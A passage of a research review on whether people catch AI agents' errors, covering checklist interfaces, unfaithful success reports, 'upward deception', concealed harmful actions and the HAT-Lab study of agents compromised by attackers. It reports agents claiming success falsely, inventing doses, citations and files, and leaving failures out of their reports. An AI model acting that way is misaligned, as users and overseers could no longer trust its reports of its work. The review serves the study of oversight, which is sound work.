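The third study had a soft limit of five minutes per task, which affects how its detection rate should be interpreted. A timer turned red when time was up, and the researcher gently reminded anyone who had not noticed. In the second study, which had no such limit, people spent between six and nine minutes on a task, although this included thinking aloud and typing their reasons. The limit probably cut some checks short. It may have mattered more with the step list, where catching an error took four and a half minutes on average, but the data don't show whether it did.

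The second is that people could use the browser however they liked, and many did the task again themselves. Someone who looks up the Philadelphia museum's prices and does the sum will find the mistake with either interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference between the interfaces' results.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants had five minutes per task and gave 42 correct answers with the ordinary interface. They opened an outside browser for all but two of those answers. Some went straight to the browser and did the task themselves, while others repeated the agent's steps one by one to see whether they got the same result.

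The 54% therefore includes errors that people found by redoing the work, not only those they found in the trace. Several participants in the third study said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. One expected to check only some of the requirements if there were too many. People would probably catch fewer than half of such errors in real tasks, unless they had more reason to care about a real task than a study task.

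The three studies involved only 28 different people, eight of whom took part twice. They worked for a technology company, so they probably understood the traces better than most of the public would. As in Yan's simulated day, they risked none of their own money, which may have made them less careful.

### Greater confidence in the errors people missed

The clearest change in the third study was in how confident people were when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the step list and 4.82 with the checklist. On the study's scale, that is a rise from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite confident".

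| Average confidence, out of 7 | Step list | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer caught | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Right answer accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the step list, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less confident when it was wrong. That doubt is useful because an unsure user can look again or hold off on a payment. With the checklist, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

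The effect is large (g = 0.85), but the result is fragile. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and an ordinary t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .05. The comparison is also one of several and is based on 11 missed errors per interface. Those errors did not come from the same people judging the same tasks, so part of the difference may be due to the people and tasks rather than the interface.

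Zhang and colleagues' test of HANSEL provides some support from a different group, 14 participants at a university. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and had to correct the wrong ones. Average confidence rose from 4.82 with the ordinary interface to 6.05 with HANSEL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, which could easily be due to chance. Participants corrected 17 of 28 wrong answers with the ordinary interface and 19 of 28 with HANSEL.

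Some of that extra confidence may have been deserved, since participants did slightly better and could see the evidence more clearly. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for the errors people missed. But they did see some participants make the same mistake of trusting a reasonable process. These participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, and then accepted the answer without checking whether it had done them correctly.

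People can also become more or less confident without changing their judgment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of people answering questions with ChatGPT, compared 47 pairs of answers that participants gave to the same question in two parts of the study. Their confidence rose in 19 pairs and fell in eight, but they changed their answer in only three.

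Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks misled users. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green mark for it. The mark looked like the result of an inspection, but it only repeated the agent's claim. One participant said the check mark made the system seem 100% confident.

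That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The new interface also added highlights, links, a summary and a list of assumptions, and any of these could have made people more confident. HANSEL raised confidence by highlighting evidence, without ticking off requirements, so check marks can't be the only cause. A better test would give some people the same checklist without marks, and others a checklist marked by a separate checker that had not seen the agent's claims.

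A checker separate from the agent would matter most when the agent's account is wrong. An agent's closing message can hide a failure, and a checklist that copies from the message would hide it too. Hossain and colleagues tested a ledger that did not rely on the agent's account, and it brought people's confidence closer to their performance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose automated judges that track each requirement, though these would also make mistakes.

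The list of assumptions seems to be a safer part of the design, because it points out what could be wrong rather than marking things as correct. Six people praised it in the second study, and two of them used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, three of the six people missed that the youth price was an estimate, and a line saying so would have told them. One participant also liked that the checklist showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other formats sounded more confident than the evidence justified.

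Even a good list leaves out what the agent never considered. In another task from the third study, the agent had to name the Apple directors who had not held a top executive position at their companies when they joined the board. Three people qualified, and the agent named one. A user could confirm that this name was right and still not know that two were missing. Nine of the twelve participants checked parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and often missed errors elsewhere. One of them trusted that the agent had searched completely but could not check this from the trace.

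## Final reports that say the task succeeded

In the studies of step lists and checklists, researchers gave participants the trace and asked them whether the answer was right. In ordinary use, someone returning to a finished task first reads the success report, the closing message in which the agent describes what it did and states that the task is complete. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers often read only this report before accepting the work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants typically compared the final screenshot with the result they expected and went through the agent's history only if the two didn't match.

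Success reports leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* covers 5,115 coding sessions in which the agent took a median of 59 actions and made about four claims in its closing message. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports left out almost as much when the work turned out fine as when a developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is not a warning sign. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to match the plan more closely than it matched the agent's actions.

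An agent's final report can falsely reassure users because it misstates what happened or leaves out a failure, or because it is so fluent and confident that they see no need to check it. The evidence on misreporting is much better, but it comes from studies of agents, not of people.

### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the records of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), the agent made at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

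They also sorted 339 such claims by type, and 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place. The passing tests made the report more convincing, and the user found out only because the project page still showed conflicts.

All 339 claims came from sessions in which the user objected and the agent then admitted the mistake, so the collection leaves out any mistakes that users didn't notice. Even when users noticed a problem, they needed a median of three more messages to sort it out.

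A single wrong claim was enough to count toward the 37%, as when an agent described a list with a "Load more" button as having infinite scroll, so the figure does not mean that more than a third of the tasks failed. Stricter definitions give much lower figures. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that the description strongly disagreed with the code in 1.7% of the changes agents proposed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but each had only 12 runs, so a rate as high as one in five could have gone undetected.

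Someone deciding whether to trust a success report most needs to know how often the agent admits that a task has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which failed. In 616 of the failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), the agent closed by claiming to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund that did not exist in the database. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

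These false announcements made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani warns that telecom is a single domain with 15 cases and differs from the others in other ways too, so the gap may not mean that agents report more honestly when someone else can check.

An agent can falsely report success without hiding anything, because its own checks can miss errors. The user is then just as misinformed as if the agent had concealed the failure. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents almost always checked their work, but their checks caught only 61% of wrong results on average.

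### Failures that agents leave out

Other agents run into an obvious failure and still report success. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested this with 200 tasks that the agent could not complete as asked. They call the behavior "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their managers, and define it as

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $R_f$ is the final report, $\tau$ is the trajectory, and $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition holds when the report looks like a success but the run failed. Despite its name, the condition doesn't require intent to mislead.

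The table shows how often 11 models failed to report the problem. The third row counts only runs in which the agent also took its answer from the substitute file.

| What went wrong | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
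| The agent had no download tool | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The document to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus) |

In one run, an agent looked for the dose of a medicine, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose. When a requested document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45% of runs on average. The fake had the right file name, so a user who checked the folder would have seen the file they expected.

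These rates don't show how often users receive such reports, because Guo and colleagues built a failure into every task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and one of them, GPT-5, graded all the reports, including its own. Newer models can also report success when a task has failed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during a Gmail cleanup, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist as requested but abandoned the removals. It reported the additions but not the unfinished removals, so a user could have confirmed every statement in the report and still missed the failure.

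Users can reduce the problem by wording their requests differently. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. Removing that requirement cut GLM-4.5's rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 52.5%. In another comparison, telling the model not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate from 77.5% to 30%.

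At a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues also presented results for a dedicated tool for agents to report failures. With the tool, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. These measures also can't help with failures that the agent's own checks miss.

### Harmful actions the user never hears about

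A report can leave out harm even when the agent did exactly what the user requested. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which every screen looked harmless and the danger appeared only when the agent combined two of them. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, but according to Mei's client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Two people reviewed a sample of the tasks and would not have carried out any of the harmful ones as asked.

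The table shows how runs of two versions of one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ended. The remaining runs were incomplete.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Later build, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harmful action and told the user nothing | 76.7% | 50.3% | 14.5% |
| Did the harmful action and told the user | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Stopped and asked | 15.3% | 32.2% | 52.3% |
| Chose a safe alternative | 5.1% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

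The later build did far less harm, but all three configurations kept quiet about at least 95% of the harm they did.

In 81% to 87% of the later build's harmful runs, its reasoning explicitly described the danger before it confirmed the booking and reported success, so a user who read the reasoning could have found the problem. When the model ran without reasoning, its output almost never included the relevant fact before it acted, so the user would have had to find it in the screenshots.

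The five proprietary configurations, versions of Claude and GPT, carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. These rates were low partly because the configurations did less work of any kind. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78% of the harmless versions of the tasks, and one GPT-6.1-sol configuration completed only 24%, mostly because it ran out of steps.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues showed the reports to users, so their figures measure how often a user would receive a misleading report under test conditions, but not how many users would believe it.

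### Explanations and confident wording

It is harder to say whether fluent wording stops people from checking, because no published experiment seems to have varied only the fluency of an agent's success report and counted how often people accepted a failed task as a success. The closest evidence comes from studies of people judging AI answers and advice, so applying it to agents requires some inference.

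In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some could consult the source document, some saw its most relevant passages, and some saw supporting text written by a language model. People who saw the model's text accepted far more than 70% of the answers, so they must have accepted some wrong ones. Those who saw the source passages accepted fewer than 70%, so they rejected some correct ones. A success report resembles the model's supporting text because it is also a model's explanation of why the work is good.

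One-sided explanations seem especially risky. In the question-answering experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, misplaced trust was much higher when people saw only the case for an answer than in the other conditions. An agent's success report is usually one-sided in the same way.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of an AI's predictions were. More persuasive explanations did not make people more accurate. They made people rely more on the AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide, which doesn't fit the idea that good writing makes people skip the work of judging. They may have spent the extra time reading the argument instead of testing it.

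People can abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's wrong one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When they were right and the AI was wrong, those with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32% of the time, and those without it did so 40% of the time. Someone who has delegated a task usually has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's, so they may be easier to mislead.

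Explanations sometimes help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The benefit came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in the criterion, toward accepting advice, than an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

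Drawing attention to possible weaknesses seems more promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) took AI-written plans, some with errors, and added different prompts to them. People missed errors least often with prompts about the plan's assumptions, and most often with "what if" questions. Similarly, participants in the checklist study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the list of assumptions.

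A statement of uncertainty in the report might work in a similar way, but only if it appears more often when the work is wrong. An agent whose own checks miss four in ten wrong results will often state no uncertainty when its work is wrong. Researchers could test whether such statements make users check more by using a measure from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which recorded whether people followed a model's links or searched the web themselves, as well as whether they accepted its answer.

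An earlier experiment, described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. By that standard, a link to the shopping cart would help a user more than another well-written paragraph about its contents.

### An invented example with 100 tasks

Suppose that an agent carries out 100 tasks and 20 go wrong. It mentions eight of the failures in its reports and says nothing about the other 12. Users open the trace for 30% of tasks, and half of those who open it catch the error. The number of failures that pass unnoticed is then

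$$12 \times (1 - 0.30 \times 0.50) = 10.2$$

The table shows what happens when some of these invented numbers change.

| | Failures not mentioned | Users who open the trace | Of those, how many catch the error | Failures unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 30% | 50% | 10.2 |
| More honest report | 6 | 30% | 50% | 5.1 |
| Clearer trace | 12 | 30% | 75% | 9.3 |
| Users check twice as often | 12 | 60% | 50% | 8.4 |
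| More polished report, same content | 12 | 15% | 50% | 11.1 |
| More honest report, users check half as often | 6 | 15% | 50% | 5.6 |

A better report helps by leaving out fewer of the agent's failures. Halving the number of unmentioned failures helps more than doubling the share of users who open the trace, and it still helps a lot if users respond by checking less. But a more polished report that leaves out just as many failures does harm if it makes people check less.

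A report that leaves out a failure gives users no reason to open the trace, so the 30% can rise only if users make a habit of checking some tasks even when everything seems fine. The 30% is probably too high for these 12 tasks anyway. If people mainly open the trace when a result looks wrong, they will open it less often for failures that look like successes. If they open it for only 10% of the 12, 11.4 failures go unnoticed.

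*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that design 3D objects, defines two useful measures. The silent-failure rate is the share of attempts in which the agent reports that it is done and the object looks valid but fails a check. Here that would be 12% if all 12 results wrongly reported as done look valid. Claim precision is the share of "done" reports that are true. If the agent reports success on everything except the eight failures it mentions, its claim precision is 80 out of 92, or 87%.

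This makes it easy to see why people read the report without opening the trace. Opening all 92 traces would take seven hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each. It would catch six errors, which is more than an hour of work per error. That may be worth the time for payments, but hardly for grocery orders.

### Do people need summaries anyway?

Summaries still seem necessary, because few people will read 59 actions for every task. People found even Magentic-UI's step list tedious.

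In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people used traces to answer questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They did better with a structured view than with an ordinary log. But the researchers gave them the traces and asked about errors, so the result helps show how often users catch an error once they open a trace, but not how many would open one.

Users need a summary, but the agent doesn't have to write all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* proposes that the interface mark any claim about an outcome that no action in the log verified. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. A mark next to that sentence would have shown the user which claim to doubt.

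Software can already do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for them. Advani used a much simpler program that looks for word patterns that suggest a false success. By flagging 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the conversations it flagged were not false successes. Neither study tested whether users who saw the flags would act on them.

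A detector that checks the claims in a report is also weakest where the agent says nothing. It might catch the Gmail report, because the agent claimed deletions that never happened. To find the songs that the agent never removed from the playlist, the detector would have to start from the user's request and look for anything the agent had not done. Even that would not help Mei Lin, because the colleague asked for the booking and the agent made it, so a report of success would be accurate.

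## Agents turned against their users, and users not told to look for it

In most experiments on noticing, participants know that checking the agent is their job. For *Are You Sure?*, published in February 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues tampered with agents and had 303 people use them for realistic work, without telling participants that the study was about security.

The researchers call the danger "agent-mediated deception". An attacker corrupts an agent, much as in the invoice case, and the agent then misleads the person it works for. The researchers expect people to be less wary of this than of an unsolicited phishing email, because the user asked for the agent's work.

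### Nine jobs with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues built a test platform called HAT-Lab, with nine tasks. Each participant did three of them in a session of about 40 minutes. Each task gave participants a role, such as a manager choosing the best job candidate, and working materials such as CVs, an inbox or program code.

The researchers sorted the deceptions by the kind of trust they break. Users trust that what an agent perceives is genuine, that it remembers correctly and keeps tasks separate, and that it uses its tools as requested.

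| The agent's job | What went wrong | Trust broken |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | A letter contained an odd spelling | What it perceives |
| Choose a job candidate | It ranked one applicant too highly | What it perceives |
| Write a medical report | It greatly overstated a patient's depression | What it perceives |
| Assess a candidate's code | Its assessment was wrong | What it perceives |
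| Answer a question with web sources | It stopped searching and invented citations | What it perceives |
| Advise on a software library | It recommended a malicious one | What it remembers |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | It put private health details in the flight booking | What it remembers |
| Handle email | It sent personal information to an outsider and deleted the evidence | What it remembers |
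| Compare transport options | It overstated one company's price | What it does |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In trials before the study, the deceptions worked 98.9% of the time, so almost every participant would have encountered one in every task.

### What the 8.6% counts

For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. The paper's headline figure, that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, covers only the group that saw a one-time disclaimer at the start. Two other groups had stronger warnings and noticed more.

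| | One-time disclaimer | Constant reminder | Interrupting alert | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 60 | 60 | 303 |
| Tasks | 549 | 180 | 180 | 909 |
| Noticed something unusual | 8.6% (47) | 20.0% (36) | 25.0% (45) | 14.1% (128) |

The figure also seems to count tasks, not people. The numbers in brackets are calculated from the published percentages, and they reproduce other percentages in the paper exactly. If the rates counted people, about 43 participants would have noticed something. The paper reports 85, or 28% of all participants, which makes sense if it includes everyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

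The paper's other headline figure, 2.7%, is the share of the disclaimer group's tasks (about 15 of 549) in which the participant also described the attack correctly. This standard is demanding, because someone who wrote that a fare looked too high might have noticed the deception without being able to explain it.

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output. Comparing this with the 8.6% makes them look more overconfident than they were, because the 75.3% is a share of people rather than tasks, and because the confidence question was about errors and unexpected behavior in general, not attacks. But confidence did not predict who would notice something. The more confident participants did so in 8.0% of tasks, and the less confident in 8.9%.

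The questionnaire may even have helped participants. The form for the cover-letter task asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, then disclosed the tampering and asked how serious it was. If participants filled in such forms one after another, they would have known what to look for by the second one.

### How often people would notice something anyway

The researchers tampered with every task, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. Some participants would presumably have found something unusual in an honest agent's work too, and even a few false alarms matter when the detection rate is this low.

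Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, asked people a similar question but included a control group. They showed people in the UK five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. For one group, the fourth video was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. In that group, 32.9% said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of the people who saw only genuine videos. The sensitivity measure d′ is therefore about zero.

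The d′ of HAT-Lab's disclaimer group would be about 0.5 if participants had reported something unusual in 3% of untampered tasks, and zero if they had done so in 8.6%. A d′ of zero would mean they were no more likely to report something unusual when the agent had been attacked. But about 15 of the 47 reports correctly described the attack, so some participants did notice it. The other 32 could be correct hunches or complaints about something else, such as the agent's tone.

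A control group would also show whether the deceptions changed what people did. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent or one of two manipulative ones and compared their decisions. HAT-Lab recorded everything participants did, but both of its measures of susceptibility come from the questionnaire. The HAT-Lab paper does not report outcomes such as how many people hired the wrong candidate, or how many would have done so without the deception.

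### Whether there was anything to see

Some deceptions left little on the screen for users to notice. The email agent deleted the evidence, and users had to look up the fare elsewhere to catch the inflated price. Other deceptions were in plain view, such as the odd spelling in the cover letter.

This made no obvious difference in the disclaimer group. Participants noticed something in 6.3% of the cover-letter tasks, 7.9% of the transport tasks and 9.3% of the email tasks. Roughly 60 people in that group did each task, so each rate represents only about four to six people, too few to rank the tasks. But hidden evidence can't fully explain why people noticed so little if they also missed a spelling mistake in a letter they had asked for.

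*SusBench* (2025) added manipulative designs to websites and afterwards asked the people who had used them whether anything had seemed unusual. Only four people, or 13.8%, suspected that the researchers had planted the designs. Some participants attributed the pop-ups and promotional offers to the way companies generally advertise and collect data. Some probably saw the designs but thought them too trivial to mention, since the question asked only whether anything had seemed unusual.

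A more specific question would help. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked people who had noticed bias in an online bookshop's recommendations to pick out the favored books. With a question like that, researchers can tell people who recognized the problem but can't explain how it arose from people who were suspicious of the wrong thing.

### Expecting to find errors

When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether an agent's answers were correct, they caught 54% of the wrong ones, about six times HAT-Lab's 8.6%. These participants only had to judge answers, and they could check each one before replying. HAT-Lab's participants had work to finish and were asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual.

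Expectation may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differed in their tasks, errors and questions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* also kept its purpose from participants, and they reported noticing a dark pattern in about a third of the cases they oversaw. So the rate of unprompted noticing can vary a lot between studies.

An older experiment on email isolates the effect of expectation better. For *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people each managed 50 emails in a role-play, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew handled the phishing emails better and took longer to decide. The researchers attribute the better handling to people being better able to tell phishing from real emails, not to their being more willing to call an email phishing.

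This is the best reason to think that studies in which people are explicitly asked to check for problems overestimate how often people notice them in everyday life. But knowing that something is wrong does not always help much. Lewis and colleagues told a third group that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video. The phishing emails may have been easier to identify because such emails often contain something a careful reader can check, while a good deepfake may not.

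### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced technical expertise noticed fewer attacks than others. With the disclaimer, experts noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. Experts also noticed something less often than others with each of the two stronger warnings.

The difference is too small to conclude much from. Across all three groups, experts noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and the others in 84 of 552 (15.2%). Even if every task counts as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from experts noticing something about two percentage points more often to about seven points less often.

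The gap looks more striking in the code tasks, where expertise should have helped. None of the experts noticed anything wrong with the malicious library, while 8.1% of the others did. In the code assessment, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of the others noticed something. But 8.1% and 13.5% would correspond to three and five people out of 37, so one or two people could change the comparison. The others were not beginners either, since the researchers steered these tasks toward people with relevant backgrounds.

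Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, against 10.7% for those with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People with formal training in information systems also did worse overall in *Phishing for the Truth*.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and trust the process behind it. They may well be right, but the study doesn't test this. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection, which is still a problem for a company that relies on its engineers to catch a compromised agent.

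### Six ways of missing it

The researchers identified six patterns of failure from participants' comments. The main one was focusing too narrowly on the task. One participant noticed no risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving problems, and only 24% of the disclaimer group confirmed that they had noticed the disclaimer.

In several patterns, people stop checking too early. In "partial verification", someone checks the first few results and accepts the rest. One student said that if those matched, "I trusted the bot". In "vigilance degradation", good experiences gradually lead people to check less. After a session with agents that the researchers had tampered with, a teacher who used to believe that AI output needed double or triple checking decided that "this was just fine".

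In the remaining patterns, people find a reason not to worry. Some accept the security risk because the agent is so useful ("utility override"). Some assume an agent that performs well must also be safe ("algorithmic adherence"), and others take a security warning as a sign of a well-made system ("transparency preference").

These descriptions are recognizable, but Li and colleagues don't say how many people fitted each one. They also propose that the patterns build on each other, with people first appreciating the agent's usefulness, then checking it less, and finally giving up their own judgment. They support this sequence with a handful of remarks, and a session of three tasks is too short to watch a person go through it.

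Participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed something unusual in 24.3% of tasks, against 6.9% for the rest. The researchers take this as support for a "security mindset" of active questioning. But participants reported both things after the task, and anyone who had spotted something strange would naturally say the output was not what they expected. The finding that people who relied on their personal judgment noticed more has the same weakness.

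Measuring trust before the tasks avoids this problem, but the results conflict. The 85 people who noticed something started out slightly less trusting (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). In another analysis in the same paper, noticing rates barely differed by initial trust (8.2% and 8.3%).

### Sensing a risk and acting on it

Li and colleagues also describe an "Awareness-Action Gap", concluding that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. Participants rated the tampering with the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time.

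The severity ratings can't show that people thought of a task as risky while doing it, because people gave them only after the questionnaire had revealed the tampering. Someone who learns that an agent exaggerated a patient's depression can easily call that serious, even if the task hadn't seemed risky before. Across the nine tasks, people also tended to notice the tampering more often where they rated it as more severe, which is the opposite of what a gap between perceived risk and noticing would suggest.

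A study can find such a gap only if it measures noticing and acting separately, as *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) did with chatbots. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics at scripted points, such as flattering the user or favoring a brand. Participants could flag manipulative messages, and the researchers also recorded whether they followed the AI's recommendations.

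Four fifths of the participants flagged no manipulative messages. In one group, a separate program watched the conversation and warned people as soon as it detected a manipulative tactic. People in this group flagged no more messages than the others, perhaps because some saw no point in flagging what the program had already pointed out. But they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warnings.

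People also did not always resist manipulation they noticed. They flagged the AI pretending to have human feelings or experiences more often than any other tactic, 14.0% of the time, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which shoppers who correctly recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product. HAT-Lab's low figure doesn't measure how many people an attacker would have harmed, because some people who noticed nothing may have ignored the agent's advice for other reasons, and some who noticed may have followed it.

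### Warnings that interrupt and are cheap to check

The interrupting alert in HAT-Lab stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Other reports of something unusual rose only from 5.8% to 7.8% (calculated by subtraction), so the alert seems to have directed people to the real problem rather than making them generally more suspicious, although some may have repeated information from the alert.

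Even so, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks with the alert, which in effect warned them that something was wrong.

Li and colleagues conclude that a warning must interrupt users to be effective. But the constant reminder, a small icon and message beside each of the agent's replies, interrupted nobody and still reached 20.0%. The alert's five-point lead over it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer differs more clearly from the two stronger warnings, but the groups may have differed in more than their warnings. The paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while its results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people had an equal chance of joining each group, such a split would almost never occur.

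They also conclude that a warning works only if the user can check it easily. They base this on how much the alert helped in different tasks.

| Noticed something unusual | One-time disclaimer | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Transport options | 7.9% | 15% |

Looking at a letter again or clicking on a citation takes less work than comparing fares or tracing what happened to an email. If participants were split evenly across the tasks, about 20 people did each one with the alert, so 50% is ten people and 15% is three. The pattern is probably real when the results for each pair of tasks are combined. But the researchers did not measure how much work checking took, and in the email task the agent had deleted what the user would have needed to see. An alert in that task would have to include the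 evidence, such as a copy of the message the agent sent.

People who saw the stronger warnings but missed the deception often said their trust in AI had gone up. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who missed every deception despite the alert also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who caught one (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). This is worrying because a real detector will miss some attacks, and users who take its presence as proof of safety are worse off when it does.

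Requiring more effort from users does not seem to help. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues had people write a reply to each timely warning, participants followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not a clear improvement over having no warnings. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the written reply might still help or hurt somewhat.

### Learning from being deceived

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people learn from harmless attacks. Of the participants who noticed an attack when given either of the stronger warnings, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future.

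That leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who presumably need the training most. Those who noticed had also started out with less trust, and some would have been careful anyway. Reading about the tampering in the questionnaire may also have been enough to make people cautious, without the experience of being deceived. Above all, the 90% figure reflects only stated intentions. The researchers did not test whether anyone caught more deceptions afterwards, and participants' earlier confidence in their own abilities had no predictive value.

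Other evidence on whether preparing people helps is mixed. Telling people that a study was about phishing made them better at spotting it, but they used that knowledge immediately. In *AI Watchdog*, briefing people on manipulative tactics before the conversations did not significantly reduce how often they followed the AI's recommendations.

Hakim and colleagues (2020) suggest that the best way to measure susceptibility to phishing may be to send people a phishing email at home or at work when they don't expect one. The equivalent for agents would be to plant a harmless deception in people's ordinary work some weeks after the training, and to compare them with untrained colleagues. Some of the work would have to be free of tampering, to show whether the training had made people better at recognizing a compromised agent or only more suspicious of every agent.

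## Long trajectories, rare errors and limited time

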